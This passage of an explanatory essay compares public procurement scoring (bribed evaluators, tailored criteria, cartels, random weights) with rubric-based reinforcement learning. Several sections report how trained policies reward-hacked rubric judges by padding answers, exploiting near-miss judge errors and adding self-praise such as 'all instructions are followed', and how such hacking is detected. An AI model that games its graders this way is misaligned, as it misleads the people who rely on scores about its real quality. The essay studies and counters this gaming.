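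Comparing tenders within an agency controls for lasting differences between agencies, which makes these estimates more credible as causal effects. But an agency may still choose its formula to suit a particular contract. The data also don't include the quality criteria or how well the contractors performed.

### Every yes-or-no criterion is a pass mark

The bicarbonate rubric gives 4 points to an answer that explains why a partial correction comes first. One adequate sentence earns all 4, and a much better explanation earns no more. A firm would stop at that sentence because going further costs money. A policy has no such expense. Once its explanation is adequate, training no longer rewards improving it, but also doesn't reward cutting it to the minimum unless space is short.

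The judge's errors soften the edge. Suppose the judge perceives an explanation of quality $x$ with a random error of typical size $s$ and passes it if the perceived quality is at least $c$. The chance of passing is $\Phi((x-c)/s)$, and a small improvement raises the expected points at the rate

$$\frac{w}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{s}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. The rate is $0.40\,w/s$ at the edge and only $0.05\,w/s$ at a distance of $2s$ on either side. The policy therefore has a reason to go slightly past the pass mark, as a firm might if it feared a strict panel. But a policy whose explanations are far below the pass mark gets almost no encouragement to improve them.

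Graded criteria can help when every answer falls below the pass mark. Suppose four answers deserve 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a criterion with a pass mark of 0.5, and are otherwise equal. With yes-or-no verdicts, all four fail and their advantages are zero. With graded marks, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the policy learns which answer was least bad.

However, GRPO would produce the same advantages if the marks were 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, because it divides by the standard deviation. If those small differences were only noise, training would amplify it. A yes-or-no verdict would treat the four answers as equal. Coarse verdicts thus discard some noise and some information, and which matters more depends on how finely the judge can distinguish answers.

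In their survey, Shan and Shao describe yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and criteria with several described levels as a middle ground. They do not measure this trade-off. A single overall mark did well in "Rubrics as Rewards" and in the medical experiments, but this is only indirect evidence for graded scores. The variants that used an overall mark also dropped the weighted sum, so the benefit may have come from judging the answer as a whole.

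*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a veto with saturation functions. The veto cancels the credit for other criteria when an answer fails a critical one. A saturation function acts as a gradual cap, giving less extra credit for each further gain on a criterion. This discourages a policy from perfecting one aspect of its answers and neglecting the rest.

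A curve that flattens from the start increases the reward for mentioning everything without analysing any of it, which is how the medical policy gamed its rubric. If a mark of $x$ earned $\sqrt{x}$, an answer that scored 10% on each of ten equally weighted criteria would earn 3.2, while an answer that scored 100% on one and 0% on the rest would earn 1. Under a straight rule, both would earn 1. A curve that stays straight up to a fairly high mark and flattens only above it largely avoids this problem.

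### Length limits and length penalties

A length limit is a cut-off, while a length penalty reduces the reward for each word. Both are meant to stop a policy from padding its answers, but neither distinguishes padding from useful text.

Suppose a penalty of 0.06 applies to every 100 characters of an answer to the bicarbonate question. Telling the doctor that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis takes 80 characters and earns 2 of the 22 points. That adds 0.09 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.05, so the policy keeps the sentence even though the doctor doesn't need it. Explaining why a partial correction comes first, which the doctor does need, takes 400 characters and earns 4 points. That adds 0.18 and the penalty subtracts 0.24, so the policy drops the explanation. A strict length limit has the same effect when space runs out, because the policy does best by keeping whatever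 earns the most points per character.

This may be why halving the length limit in the medical experiments barely improved appropriateness. A limit makes the policy choose between criteria, but this improves the answer only if the important criteria also earn more points per word.

A pass mark could also explain why lowering the weight on the length limit had so little effect in the GDPO experiments, where an answer either met the limit or didn't. If the model can meet the limit without losing anything else, even a small reward is enough to make it do so, and a larger one changes little. Giving the length reward only to correct answers probably worked better because a wrong answer then earned nothing for being short.

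### Smooth scores or all-or-nothing groups

Smooth scores avoid cut-offs, but adding them up lets progress on easy criteria make up for failure on hard ones. All-or-nothing groups limit this but create a pass mark that is harder to reach. The table shows this difficulty for a group of five criteria when a policy writes eight answers and meets each criterion independently.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of completing the group | Chance that the eight verdicts differ |
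|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |

The group of criteria has no effect on the update when the verdicts are all the same. For a policy that meets each criterion half the time, this happens in 78% of cases, even though some of its answers might meet four criteria and others only one. The same group works well for a policy that is already fairly good.

One compromise is to raise the share of criteria met to a power $r$. With $r=1$, this is ordinary partial credit, and as $r$ grows it approaches all-or-nothing scoring. With $r=3$, meeting one criterion out of five earns about 1% of the group's points instead of 20%, meeting three earns about 22%, and meeting four earns about 51%. Isolated easy points are then worth little, but the reward still separates a nearly complete answer from a poor one. A criterion that the user can't do without still needs a veto,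 since an answer that gets only the triage wrong would otherwise keep about half the points.

In the medical experiments, giving ProRubric's groups partial credit made almost no difference to coverage or appropriateness. Each question had only two to five groups, each written around one stage of a consultation, so the policy may have completed groups often enough to learn from them without partial credit.

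## Quality that is misjudged, promised but not delivered, or never scored

Pass marks, groups and vetoes all rely on accurate scores. But a score can differ from the quality a buyer gets because an evaluator misjudged the bid, the winner didn't deliver what it promised, or no criterion covered the quality in question.

### Bribed evaluators

Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, model an official who scores the quality of bids and takes bribes. Two firms each submit a quality, a price and a bribe. The official can exaggerate the quality of one bid by an amount worth up to $m$, and does so for the firm offering the larger bribe if the exaggeration would make that firm win. Only the winner pays its bribe.

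Bribery leaves the bids without a clear order, so the more efficient firm won't necessarily win, even though it can afford the larger bribe. Suppose the official can exaggerate quality by €30,000, and three offers have the same quality.

| Offer | Bribe | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €100,000 |
| 2 | €20,000 | €120,000 |
| 3 | €40,000 | €140,000 |

Offer 2 beats Offer 1 because the official's help outweighs its higher price, and Offer 3 beats Offer 2 for the same reason. But Offer 1 beats Offer 3 because the official can't hide a €40,000 price difference. As in rock, paper, scissors, no offer beats both of the others, so a weaker firm that varies its bribe unpredictably is hard to beat.

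Let $\Delta$ be the efficient firm's advantage, meaning how much more surplus it can generate than its rival. If $m$ is greater than $\Delta/3$, the efficient firm wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{6m}.$$

The table shows what happens if the advantage is €30,000.

| Largest exaggeration | Efficient firm's chance of winning | Its average price above cost |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 100% | €30,000 |
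| €10,000 | 100% | €20,000 |
| €20,000 | 75% | €50,000 |
| €60,000 | 58% | €130,000 |

A little corruption helps the buyer, because the efficient firm cuts its price until its rival can't win by bribing the official. With more corruption, both firms raise their prices and the less efficient one often wins the contract. Once the official can exaggerate quality by more than about 1.24 times the efficient firm's advantage, even that firm earns more than it would in an honest tender, so neither bidder has a reason to complain.

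Burguet and Che's remedy is to give quality less weight, because an exaggerated mark then earns fewer points. In the earlier example, each unit of quality was worth 10 to the buyer and $q$ units cost the firm $q^2$. If an official can add half a unit to a firm's mark, the best weight falls from 10 to 8 and the firm offers 4 units instead of 5. Any handicap the buyer places on the stronger firm should also leave it some advantage, because bribes do the most harm when firms are evenly matched.

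### Criteria written for one firm

In China, a panel of at least five randomly chosen experts scores the bids in an open scoring auction. This makes evaluators harder to bribe, but officials can still write criteria that only one firm can meet. Qianmiao Chen's *Rigging the Scores* (2024) studied this practice in one province's tenders from 2006 to January 2021.

In a 2013 tender for organic fertiliser, the three bidders all had price scores between 29.5 and 30 points. The winner got 68.4 of the 70 quality points, while its rivals got 21.2 and 17.2, which brought the totals to 98.3, 51.2 and 46.7. The winner later admitted promising the official in charge 5% of the contract's value, and the official went to prison for seven years.

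A firm facing real competition wouldn't win by 47 points, because it could have charged more and still won. Chen based a statistical test on this observation. The test uses each losing bid to estimate the firm's pseudotype, here the highest score it could have offered without making a loss. It flags a tender if the losers' pseudotypes are much lower than expected for genuine rivals of such a winner. It flags about 65% of tenders, or 57% after correcting for false alarms.

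Bidders who collude without an official's help could produce the same gaps. Chen considers this less likely because about 86% of the pairs of firms that bid against each other did so only once or twice.

To check the test, Chen asked five procurement experts to read the documents for 500 tenders without knowing who had bid. In one tender for security cameras, an expert noticed that only one manufacturer could supply the required test reports, and the winner offered that brand. The experts found suspicious criteria in 91% of the tenders the test had flagged and 38% of those it had not. Because they found such criteria in 75% of all 500 tenders, the 91% is weaker evidence for the test than it seems. The test and the experts agreed on 82% of the tenders, compared with about 60% expected by chance given how often each flagged a tender. So the test does detect something, and tailored criteria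 seem to be common, but the figure of 65% is rough.

In a tender with tailored criteria, every mark may be correct. The fault is in the scoring rule, so choosing evaluators at random can't fix it.

Three quarters after investigators charged an official in a government department, the share of that department's tenders that the test flagged was about 6 percentage points lower, but the improvement did not last.

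Chen also simulated two remedies. If anonymous experts removed unnecessary criteria before publication, and two more firms entered each tender as a result, the favoured winners would charge 14.5% less and offer 3.9% more quality. Raising the weight on price by 10 percentage points would lower prices by 6.6% and quality by 3.2%, with no clear benefit to the buyer overall. In the tenders that the test didn't flag, it would make the buyer worse off. Shifting weight away from quality, as Burguet and Che recommend, may therefore do little when the corruption is in the choice of criteria.

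### Favoured incumbents

Prices alone rarely prove favouritism. Camboni and Valbonesi (2019), in *Incumbent and entrant bidding in scoring rule auctions*, examined 192 Italian tenders for canteen services between 2009 and 2013. Quality accounted for about 60 of the 100 points on average, and the existing supplier won 56% of the contracts.

| Winner | Average discount from the maximum price | Average number of bidders |
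|---|---|---|
| Existing supplier | 2.44% | 2.1 |
| New supplier | 6.70% | 3.5 |

At these discounts, a buyer who sets a maximum price of €1 million would pay about €976,000 to an existing supplier and €933,000 to a new one. The two groups of tenders had similar maximum prices, quality weights and types of buyer, and the number of bidders didn't explain the difference in discounts. Camboni and Valbonesi suggest that buyers chose the weights of individual quality criteria to suit the existing supplier.

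Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. An existing supplier may win at a higher price because it offers better meals, and the data don't include food quality. As Camboni and Valbonesi point out, a cautious buyer may also favour it to keep a service that works.

Removing favouritism does not always save money either. They cite Hyytinen, Lundberg and Toivanen's (2018) study of Swedish cleaning contracts, in which a new award procedure reduced favouritism but not costs. New suppliers no longer had to overcome a disadvantage, so they bid less aggressively.

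### Promises after the award

*Corruption and competition in procurement* (Celentani and Ganuza, 2001) models an official who both awards the contract and checks the work, so a single bribe can buy a firm the contract and permission to deliver less than it promised. Having someone else inspect the work would at least force the firm to bribe two people.

A firm can also profit from a false promise without bribing anyone. In the school-cleaning tender, promising two more cleaners earned Firm A 9 points, which would let it charge €9,000 more for the same total score. If it never hires them and the town has a 30% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed €30,000 to make the false promise unprofitable. If inspections raise that chance to 90%, a penalty above €10,000 is enough.

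Bidders for Brazil's oil licences may have over-promised. In licensing rounds between 2005 and 2015, the regulator, ANP, scored companies on an upfront payment, a programme of exploration work, and local content, the share of their spending that would go to Brazilian suppliers. Local content carried 20% of the points. The promised percentages became part of the contract, with fines for falling short. But a company could ask for an exemption if Brazilian suppliers didn't offer what it needed, charged far too much, or took far too long.

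Companies later asked for many exemptions, and in 2018 ANP let them move existing contracts to lower percentages. By then the government had stopped scoring local content and was setting the percentages itself. Companies had a clear incentive to over-promise, because the points came immediately and any fine came years later. But the exemptions show only that the promises were hard to keep. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and a corruption investigation into the state oil company Petrobras pushed many Brazilian suppliers into crisis, so some companies may have made promises that looked realistic at the time. To prove that companies over-promised deliberately, we would need evidence of what they expected when they bid.

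A buyer can also penalize broken promises by scoring each firm's past performance in the next tender. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) cites an Italian case from a 2016 study by Decarolis, Pacini and Spagnolo. Price-only tenders for electricity works were associated with long blackouts, and the buyer responded by scoring past performance. Camboni and Valbonesi cite the same study as a field experiment in which this change improved results.

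The drawback is that a firm has to pay for a good record before it knows whether it will win the next contract. In the model of Andreyanov and colleagues, each firm invests less in quality when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to recover the money. Sometimes the buyer does best to favour one of two identical firms, so that they don't both bear the same costs. This is another reason an advantage for one supplier doesn't prove corruption.

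### Quality that no contract describes

The town may want cleaners who report a broken lock or are kind to a nervous child. It can't easily give points for this in a tender or sue a firm that fails to provide it. But if the town already has such cleaners, it knows this and may write the next tender so that their employer wins. In a study of prices, the town's good judgement would then count as favouritism.

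Evidence on unscored quality is thin because tender records leave it out. A trainer can measure its effect more easily, because judges can read the finished answers without a rubric and decide which they prefer.

### What a weak judge credits

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI used such comparisons to separate the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

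Their measure of gaming, the exploitation rate, considers only criteria that the policy has just started to meet in the training judge's view. At each checkpoint, 25 steps after the last, let $N_i$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $i$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_i$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}.$$

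Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 3, and the panel unanimously rejects one of the criteria worth 5 and the one worth 4. The exploitation rate is then 9/17, or 53%. A credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
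| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

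The starting values are high because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits than of all verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. The rate can also rise simply because real improvement has slowed. Suppose a policy gains 100 deserved credits and 60 mistaken ones, for a rate of 38%. If it later gains only 30 deserved credits and the same 60 mistaken ones, the rate rises to 67%, although mistakes are no more frequent.

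But real quality also seems to have fallen. On HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel scored, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members' agreement with the experts was between 79 and 81 on a scale up to 100. The strong judge scored 80 in both fields, so the panel wasn't clearly better, and some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A gap of only 4 to 6 points on this scale went with a large difference in exploitation.

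### Three kinds of error

To find out why the judges gave undeserved credit, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the training judge's explanation with the panel's in all 53,447 cases. A smaller model then sorted the results into types. The examples below are invented for the bicarbonate question.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for about 150 mEq over four hours. The answer gives the dose but not the time. |
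| Treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends a partial correction, and the judge assumes that it has explained why. |
| Accepting a related point instead of the required one | 29.4% | The answer advises close monitoring, and the judge credits it for mentioning the risk of overcorrection. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind of error made up a similar share of the total for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policy kept getting credit for the same kinds of near miss.

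The first type of error is a risk for all-or-nothing groups, which combine several criteria into one description. Judges pass this kind of requirement when an answer meets only half of it. Splitting the compound criterion would avoid this error, but success on some criteria could then again make up for failure on others.

A bribed official exaggerates quality for money, while GPT-4o-mini does so by mistake. The effect on whoever relies on the score is similar, because the extra points reflect no extra quality. The lack of a motive makes the problem easier to investigate, since a trainer can have another judge check any verdict for a small fee, whereas the Chinese case depended on confessions. It also makes the weakness easier to exploit, because a mistaken judge tends to repeat the same errors, while a corrupt official favours whoever pays most in each tender.

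### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers $o_j$ to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable those answers are with the rubric $C$ in view and without it:

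$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|o_j|}\left[\log \pi(o_j \mid x) - \log \pi(o_j \mid x, C)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $|o_j|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\pi$ is the probability the policy assigns to the answer. The gap is normally negative. At −0.2, the typical token is about 82% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes more as if it could see the rubric.

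The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across all three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

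The signal works because the policy can already satisfy much of a rubric when it sees the criteria. Given the criteria, the untrained medical model produced answers that the panel scored at 0.75, higher than any trained checkpoint achieved without seeing them. The weak judge plays no part in computing the gap, so it can't corrupt the signal directly.

However, the gap measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep improving while the answers get worse.

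### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The medical run with the strong judge had this problem. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The clinical experiment on weighted sums, described earlier, started from this reversal.

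The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

A stronger training judge reduced the fall in overall quality but didn't prevent it. Quality fell about twice as much with the weak judge as with the strong one in medicine, and five times as much in science. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

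Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward content too readily and seldom penalise mistakes. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something unwanted is absent. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

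The bicarbonate rubric has the same bias. Even its one negative criterion penalises an omission. It deducts no points for an irrelevant paragraph, or for a false statement about something the criteria don't cover.

This explanation rests on correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more weight on errors, and they ran training only once in each condition. The judges without a rubric weren't neutral. They were instructed to score conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they amount to a short rubric that tends to penalize long answers. The reversal shows that the training rubric conflicts with those standards, but not whether patients or doctors would share the judges' preference.

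Tailored tenders and incomplete rubrics both mislead even an accurate evaluator. Chinese officials who tailor a tender add irrelevant criteria so that one firm can win, while rubric writers leave out criteria that matter, usually because nobody thought of them. Experts who review a tender before publication can find an unnecessary certificate by reading the list of criteria, but finding a criterion missing from a rubric requires imagining how an answer might go wrong.

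### Planting a bias on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a second judge that looks for one worthless feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The reward is

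$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature. The bonus resembles the exaggeration in Burguet and Che's model, except that every answer with the feature gets it, not only the highest briber's.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on two data sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a collection of instruction-following tasks). The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows the step at which both the gap between the two rewards and the use of the feature had become substantial.

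| Rewarded feature | Data set | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever habits come with them, so a habit that mostly appears in poor answers has to overcome that disadvantage before it can spread.

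With only six runs, other explanations remain possible. How common the feature was at the start should also matter. Two runs, one rewarding blessings on VerInstruct and the other a format on HealthBench, showed no exploitation, and the researchers say the likely reason is that these features were rare.

Once exploitation began, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the format, which the model managed only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A firm would work harder for a larger prize, but a policy can't quickly exploit a feature it struggles to produce.

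The damage also varied by bonus. Training on HealthBench data with the clean reward raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, well below the untrained model's. With the bonuses for words and blessings, it still rose slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean reward. The best version compared early answers with late ones, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Like Chen's test for Chinese tenders, the agent infers gaming from the records alone, but here the researchers knew when the gaming had begun. All six runs contained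 exploitation, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Criteria against known tricks

Self-praise also appears without anyone planting a bias. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it undeserved credit. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the answer to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete.

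In the main runs by He and colleagues, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either new criterion meant a reward of 0. They report that the two criteria solved the problem, and that self-praise and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. They give examples but no figures. They had also trained a better judge, raising agreement with human graders from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale up to 1, and found that it was harder to fool.

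A written answer's claim to have followed all instructions is much like a firm's promise to hire more cleaners, except that the judge can check it at once. A judge who credits a false claim has therefore misjudged the answer, and the remedy is to read more carefully rather than to impose a penalty later.

Negative criteria work best against a trick that somebody has already seen and can describe in a sentence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that they also take effort to write, and proposes leaving out criteria at random instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in rubrics before training starts, much as Chen's anonymous experts would review tender documents. Neither approach removes the difficulty that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, which is that a rubric's author can list the facts a good medical answer should contain, but not every way an answer can mislead. The criterion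 against self-praise would not have stopped their medical policy from adding false claims.

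## Hidden, changing and random criteria

A firm can game a scoring rule more easily if it knows the rule in advance, so a buyer may want to keep the criteria or weights secret. But officials who keep the weights secret can also choose them after reading the bids. In the school-cleaning tender, price carries 40% of the points and Firm B beats Firm A by 69 to 66. If officials raised the weight on price to 50% and reduced the quality weights in proportion, Firm A would win by 67.5 to 65. An official with a favourite could pick whichever weight made that firm win, and the loser would find the manipulation hard to prove.

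### What EU law lets a buyer keep secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *TNS Dimarso* (2016) sets out how much a buyer has to reveal. In 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a housing survey worth an estimated €1.4 million and announced that quality and price would each count for 50 points out of 100. The panel rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low instead of giving points, and then considered the prices. Three bids got a high rating, and the cheapest of them won at €913,570. TNS Dimarso, which had the same rating and a price of €987,360, sued because the call for bids hadn't mentioned the scale.

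The court distinguished between what the buyer scores and how the panel goes about scoring it:

- The buyer must publish the criteria and their relative weights. It can state a weight as a range, or just rank the criteria if it can show that weighting them is impossible.
- The buyer can't change the weights later or apply sub-criteria that it didn't announce. It can set the weights of sub-criteria after the deadline only if this leaves the award criteria intact, wouldn't have affected how firms prepared their bids and doesn't discriminate against anyone.
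- The buyer doesn't have to publish its method of evaluation, such as a rating scale. To avoid favouritism, it must normally choose the method before opening the bids, and the method must not alter the published weights.

The court doubted that the Flemish scale met the last condition, though it left the decision to the Belgian judges. Three bids had the same rating, so price alone decided among them, although it was supposed to count for only half.

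Sanchez-Graells pointed out at the time, in *Should evaluation committees Be Banned From Using 'soft quality metrics'*, that the judgment interprets a 2004 directive the EU was already phasing out. The law firm Mills & Reeve considers the judgment's principles still relevant to current tenders. A buyer that drew its weights by lot after the deadline would probably break these rules, although publishing a range for the weights allows it a little flexibility.

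### Why random weights can balance effort

The economic argument for choosing weights at random comes from research on pay. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the exam. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier.

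Suppose a unit of the harder task takes the worker as much effort as 1.25 units of the easier one, and the worker's total cost in euros is $\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + 1.25\,e_2)^2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the units of the easier and harder task. If both tasks pay €5 per unit, the worker does 5 units of the easier task and none of the harder one. The employer could correct this by paying more for the harder task, but only if it knew which task that was. Letting workers choose between two contracts doesn't help, because each would prefer the one that pays more for the task they find easier.

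Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which task pays €10 per unit and which pays nothing. Each task still pays €5 per unit on average.

| Worker's risk aversion | Units of the easier task | Units of the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

A worker who did only the easier task would earn either a lot or nothing. Doing some of each is a form of insurance, and the more the worker dislikes risk, the more balanced the work becomes. When the worker does both tasks, the gap between them is

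$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda},$$

where $r$ is risk aversion, $\lambda$ is the relative cost of the harder task (here 1.25), $\beta$ is the higher pay rate (€10) and $k$ is the other rate as a share of it (0). A worker who is indifferent to risk looks only at the average of €5 and ignores the coin toss.

The employer has to pay more to get this balance, because a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. Paying for only one task also increases the risk from errors in measuring the work. If the errors on the two tasks are independent, they add twice as much variance to the worker's pay under the coin toss as they would if the employer paid €5 for each task.

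Ederer and colleagues prove that known pay rates are better for the employer than random weights unless three conditions hold. The employer must not know which task is easier for the worker, the worker must dislike risk enough to do both tasks, and the employer's need for balanced effort must outweigh the difference in difficulty between the tasks. Random weights do best if that difference is small, or if the worker is very averse to risk and the employer measures performance accurately. The employer can then do almost as well as if it knew the worker's preferences. These results assume that pay rises in a straight line with performance. A more complicated formula could provide the same incentives at lower cost without randomness, but workers might not understand it.

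Both tasks in the model are useful. If one of them were writing glossy method statements, a worker who found real work easier would have more reason to write them under the coin toss. Random weights spread effort over everything the buyer scores, including things the buyer shouldn't score.

### A cartel that couldn't check its members

Uncertainty about quality marks can also help a buyer by making it harder for firms to collude. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation awards about 15,000 construction contracts a year. Until 2005 it awarded almost all of them to the lowest bidder. It then gradually switched to scoring auctions, in which a bid's score was its quality mark divided by its price. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) compares about 83,000 price-only auctions with 11,600 scoring auctions.

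The winning bid averaged 94.7% of the ministry's maximum price in the price-only auctions and 89.5% in the scoring auctions. If the firms had been competing, scoring should have raised prices, since better quality costs more. The researchers conclude that many of the firms were colluding and that scoring made collusion harder.

In a typical cartel, the members agree who will win and the others bid high. If a member undercuts the chosen winner, the published prices show it. Under scoring, a member could submit the agreed price and offer better quality. The ministry published the quality marks but not the proposals, so a high mark might mean that a member had cheated or only that the engineers had been generous. To deter cheating, the cartel would have to penalise high marks even when nobody had cheated, which makes collusion less profitable.

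Contracts that came up every year show how this upset the firms' arrangements. When the two lowest prices were almost equal, the lower one was far more likely to come from the previous winner, both before and after scoring was introduced. Firms were apparently still setting prices so that the previous winner would win again. But when the two best scores were almost equal, the previous winner was no more likely than its rival to have the better one.

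The main estimates compare winning bids while controlling for the firm, the type of project and the month.

| Comparison | Difference in winning bid, in points of the maximum price |
|---|---|
| Price-only auctions: firms that had recently bid only under scoring, against firms with no recent scoring auctions | −1.6 to −2.8 |
| Scoring auctions against price-only auctions | about −2 |
| Scoring auctions with noisy quality marks (typical error of 9 points) against those with precise ones (3 points) | −3.6 |
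| Scoring against price-only auctions, for the tenth of firms with the lowest earlier bids | +4 to +7 |

The first row suggests that the cartels had weakened somewhat even where scoring didn't apply, because members had less future profit to lose by cheating. The last row also fits the theory, since firms that already competed should charge more under scoring.

The ministry also opened many auctions to uninvited bidders around the same time, which could have lowered prices. But most large contracts were already open to them, and winning bids for those contracts were also lower with scoring (88% of the maximum price, compared with 96% without it). The conclusion that secrecy caused part of the fall in prices depends on the researchers' model of how cartels work, and the data don't include the quality that firms delivered.

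Too much noise would make the cartel stable again, because members would gain nothing by secretly offering better quality if marks were close to random. Ortner and colleagues also warn that subjective marks could backfire where officials are corrupt. The Japanese committees consisted of engineers whose names stayed secret throughout their terms.

The ministry announced in advance how many points each aspect of quality could earn, so a European buyer could probably copy most of this design. It has no use for a trainer, because training involves no agreement between rivals that the design could disrupt.

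### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, which researchers at Scale AI and several universities published in August 2026, applies random weights to rubrics. At each training step, the method drops a random share $f$ of a rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i m_i w_i}.$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the method keeps criterion $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The judge still checks every criterion, so judging takes as much compute as it would without the mask.

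All the answers to a prompt share one mask. With separate masks, an answer could get the highest reward just because its mask had removed the criteria it failed. The shared mask also gives every answer the same denominator, so the denominator has no effect on the advantages.

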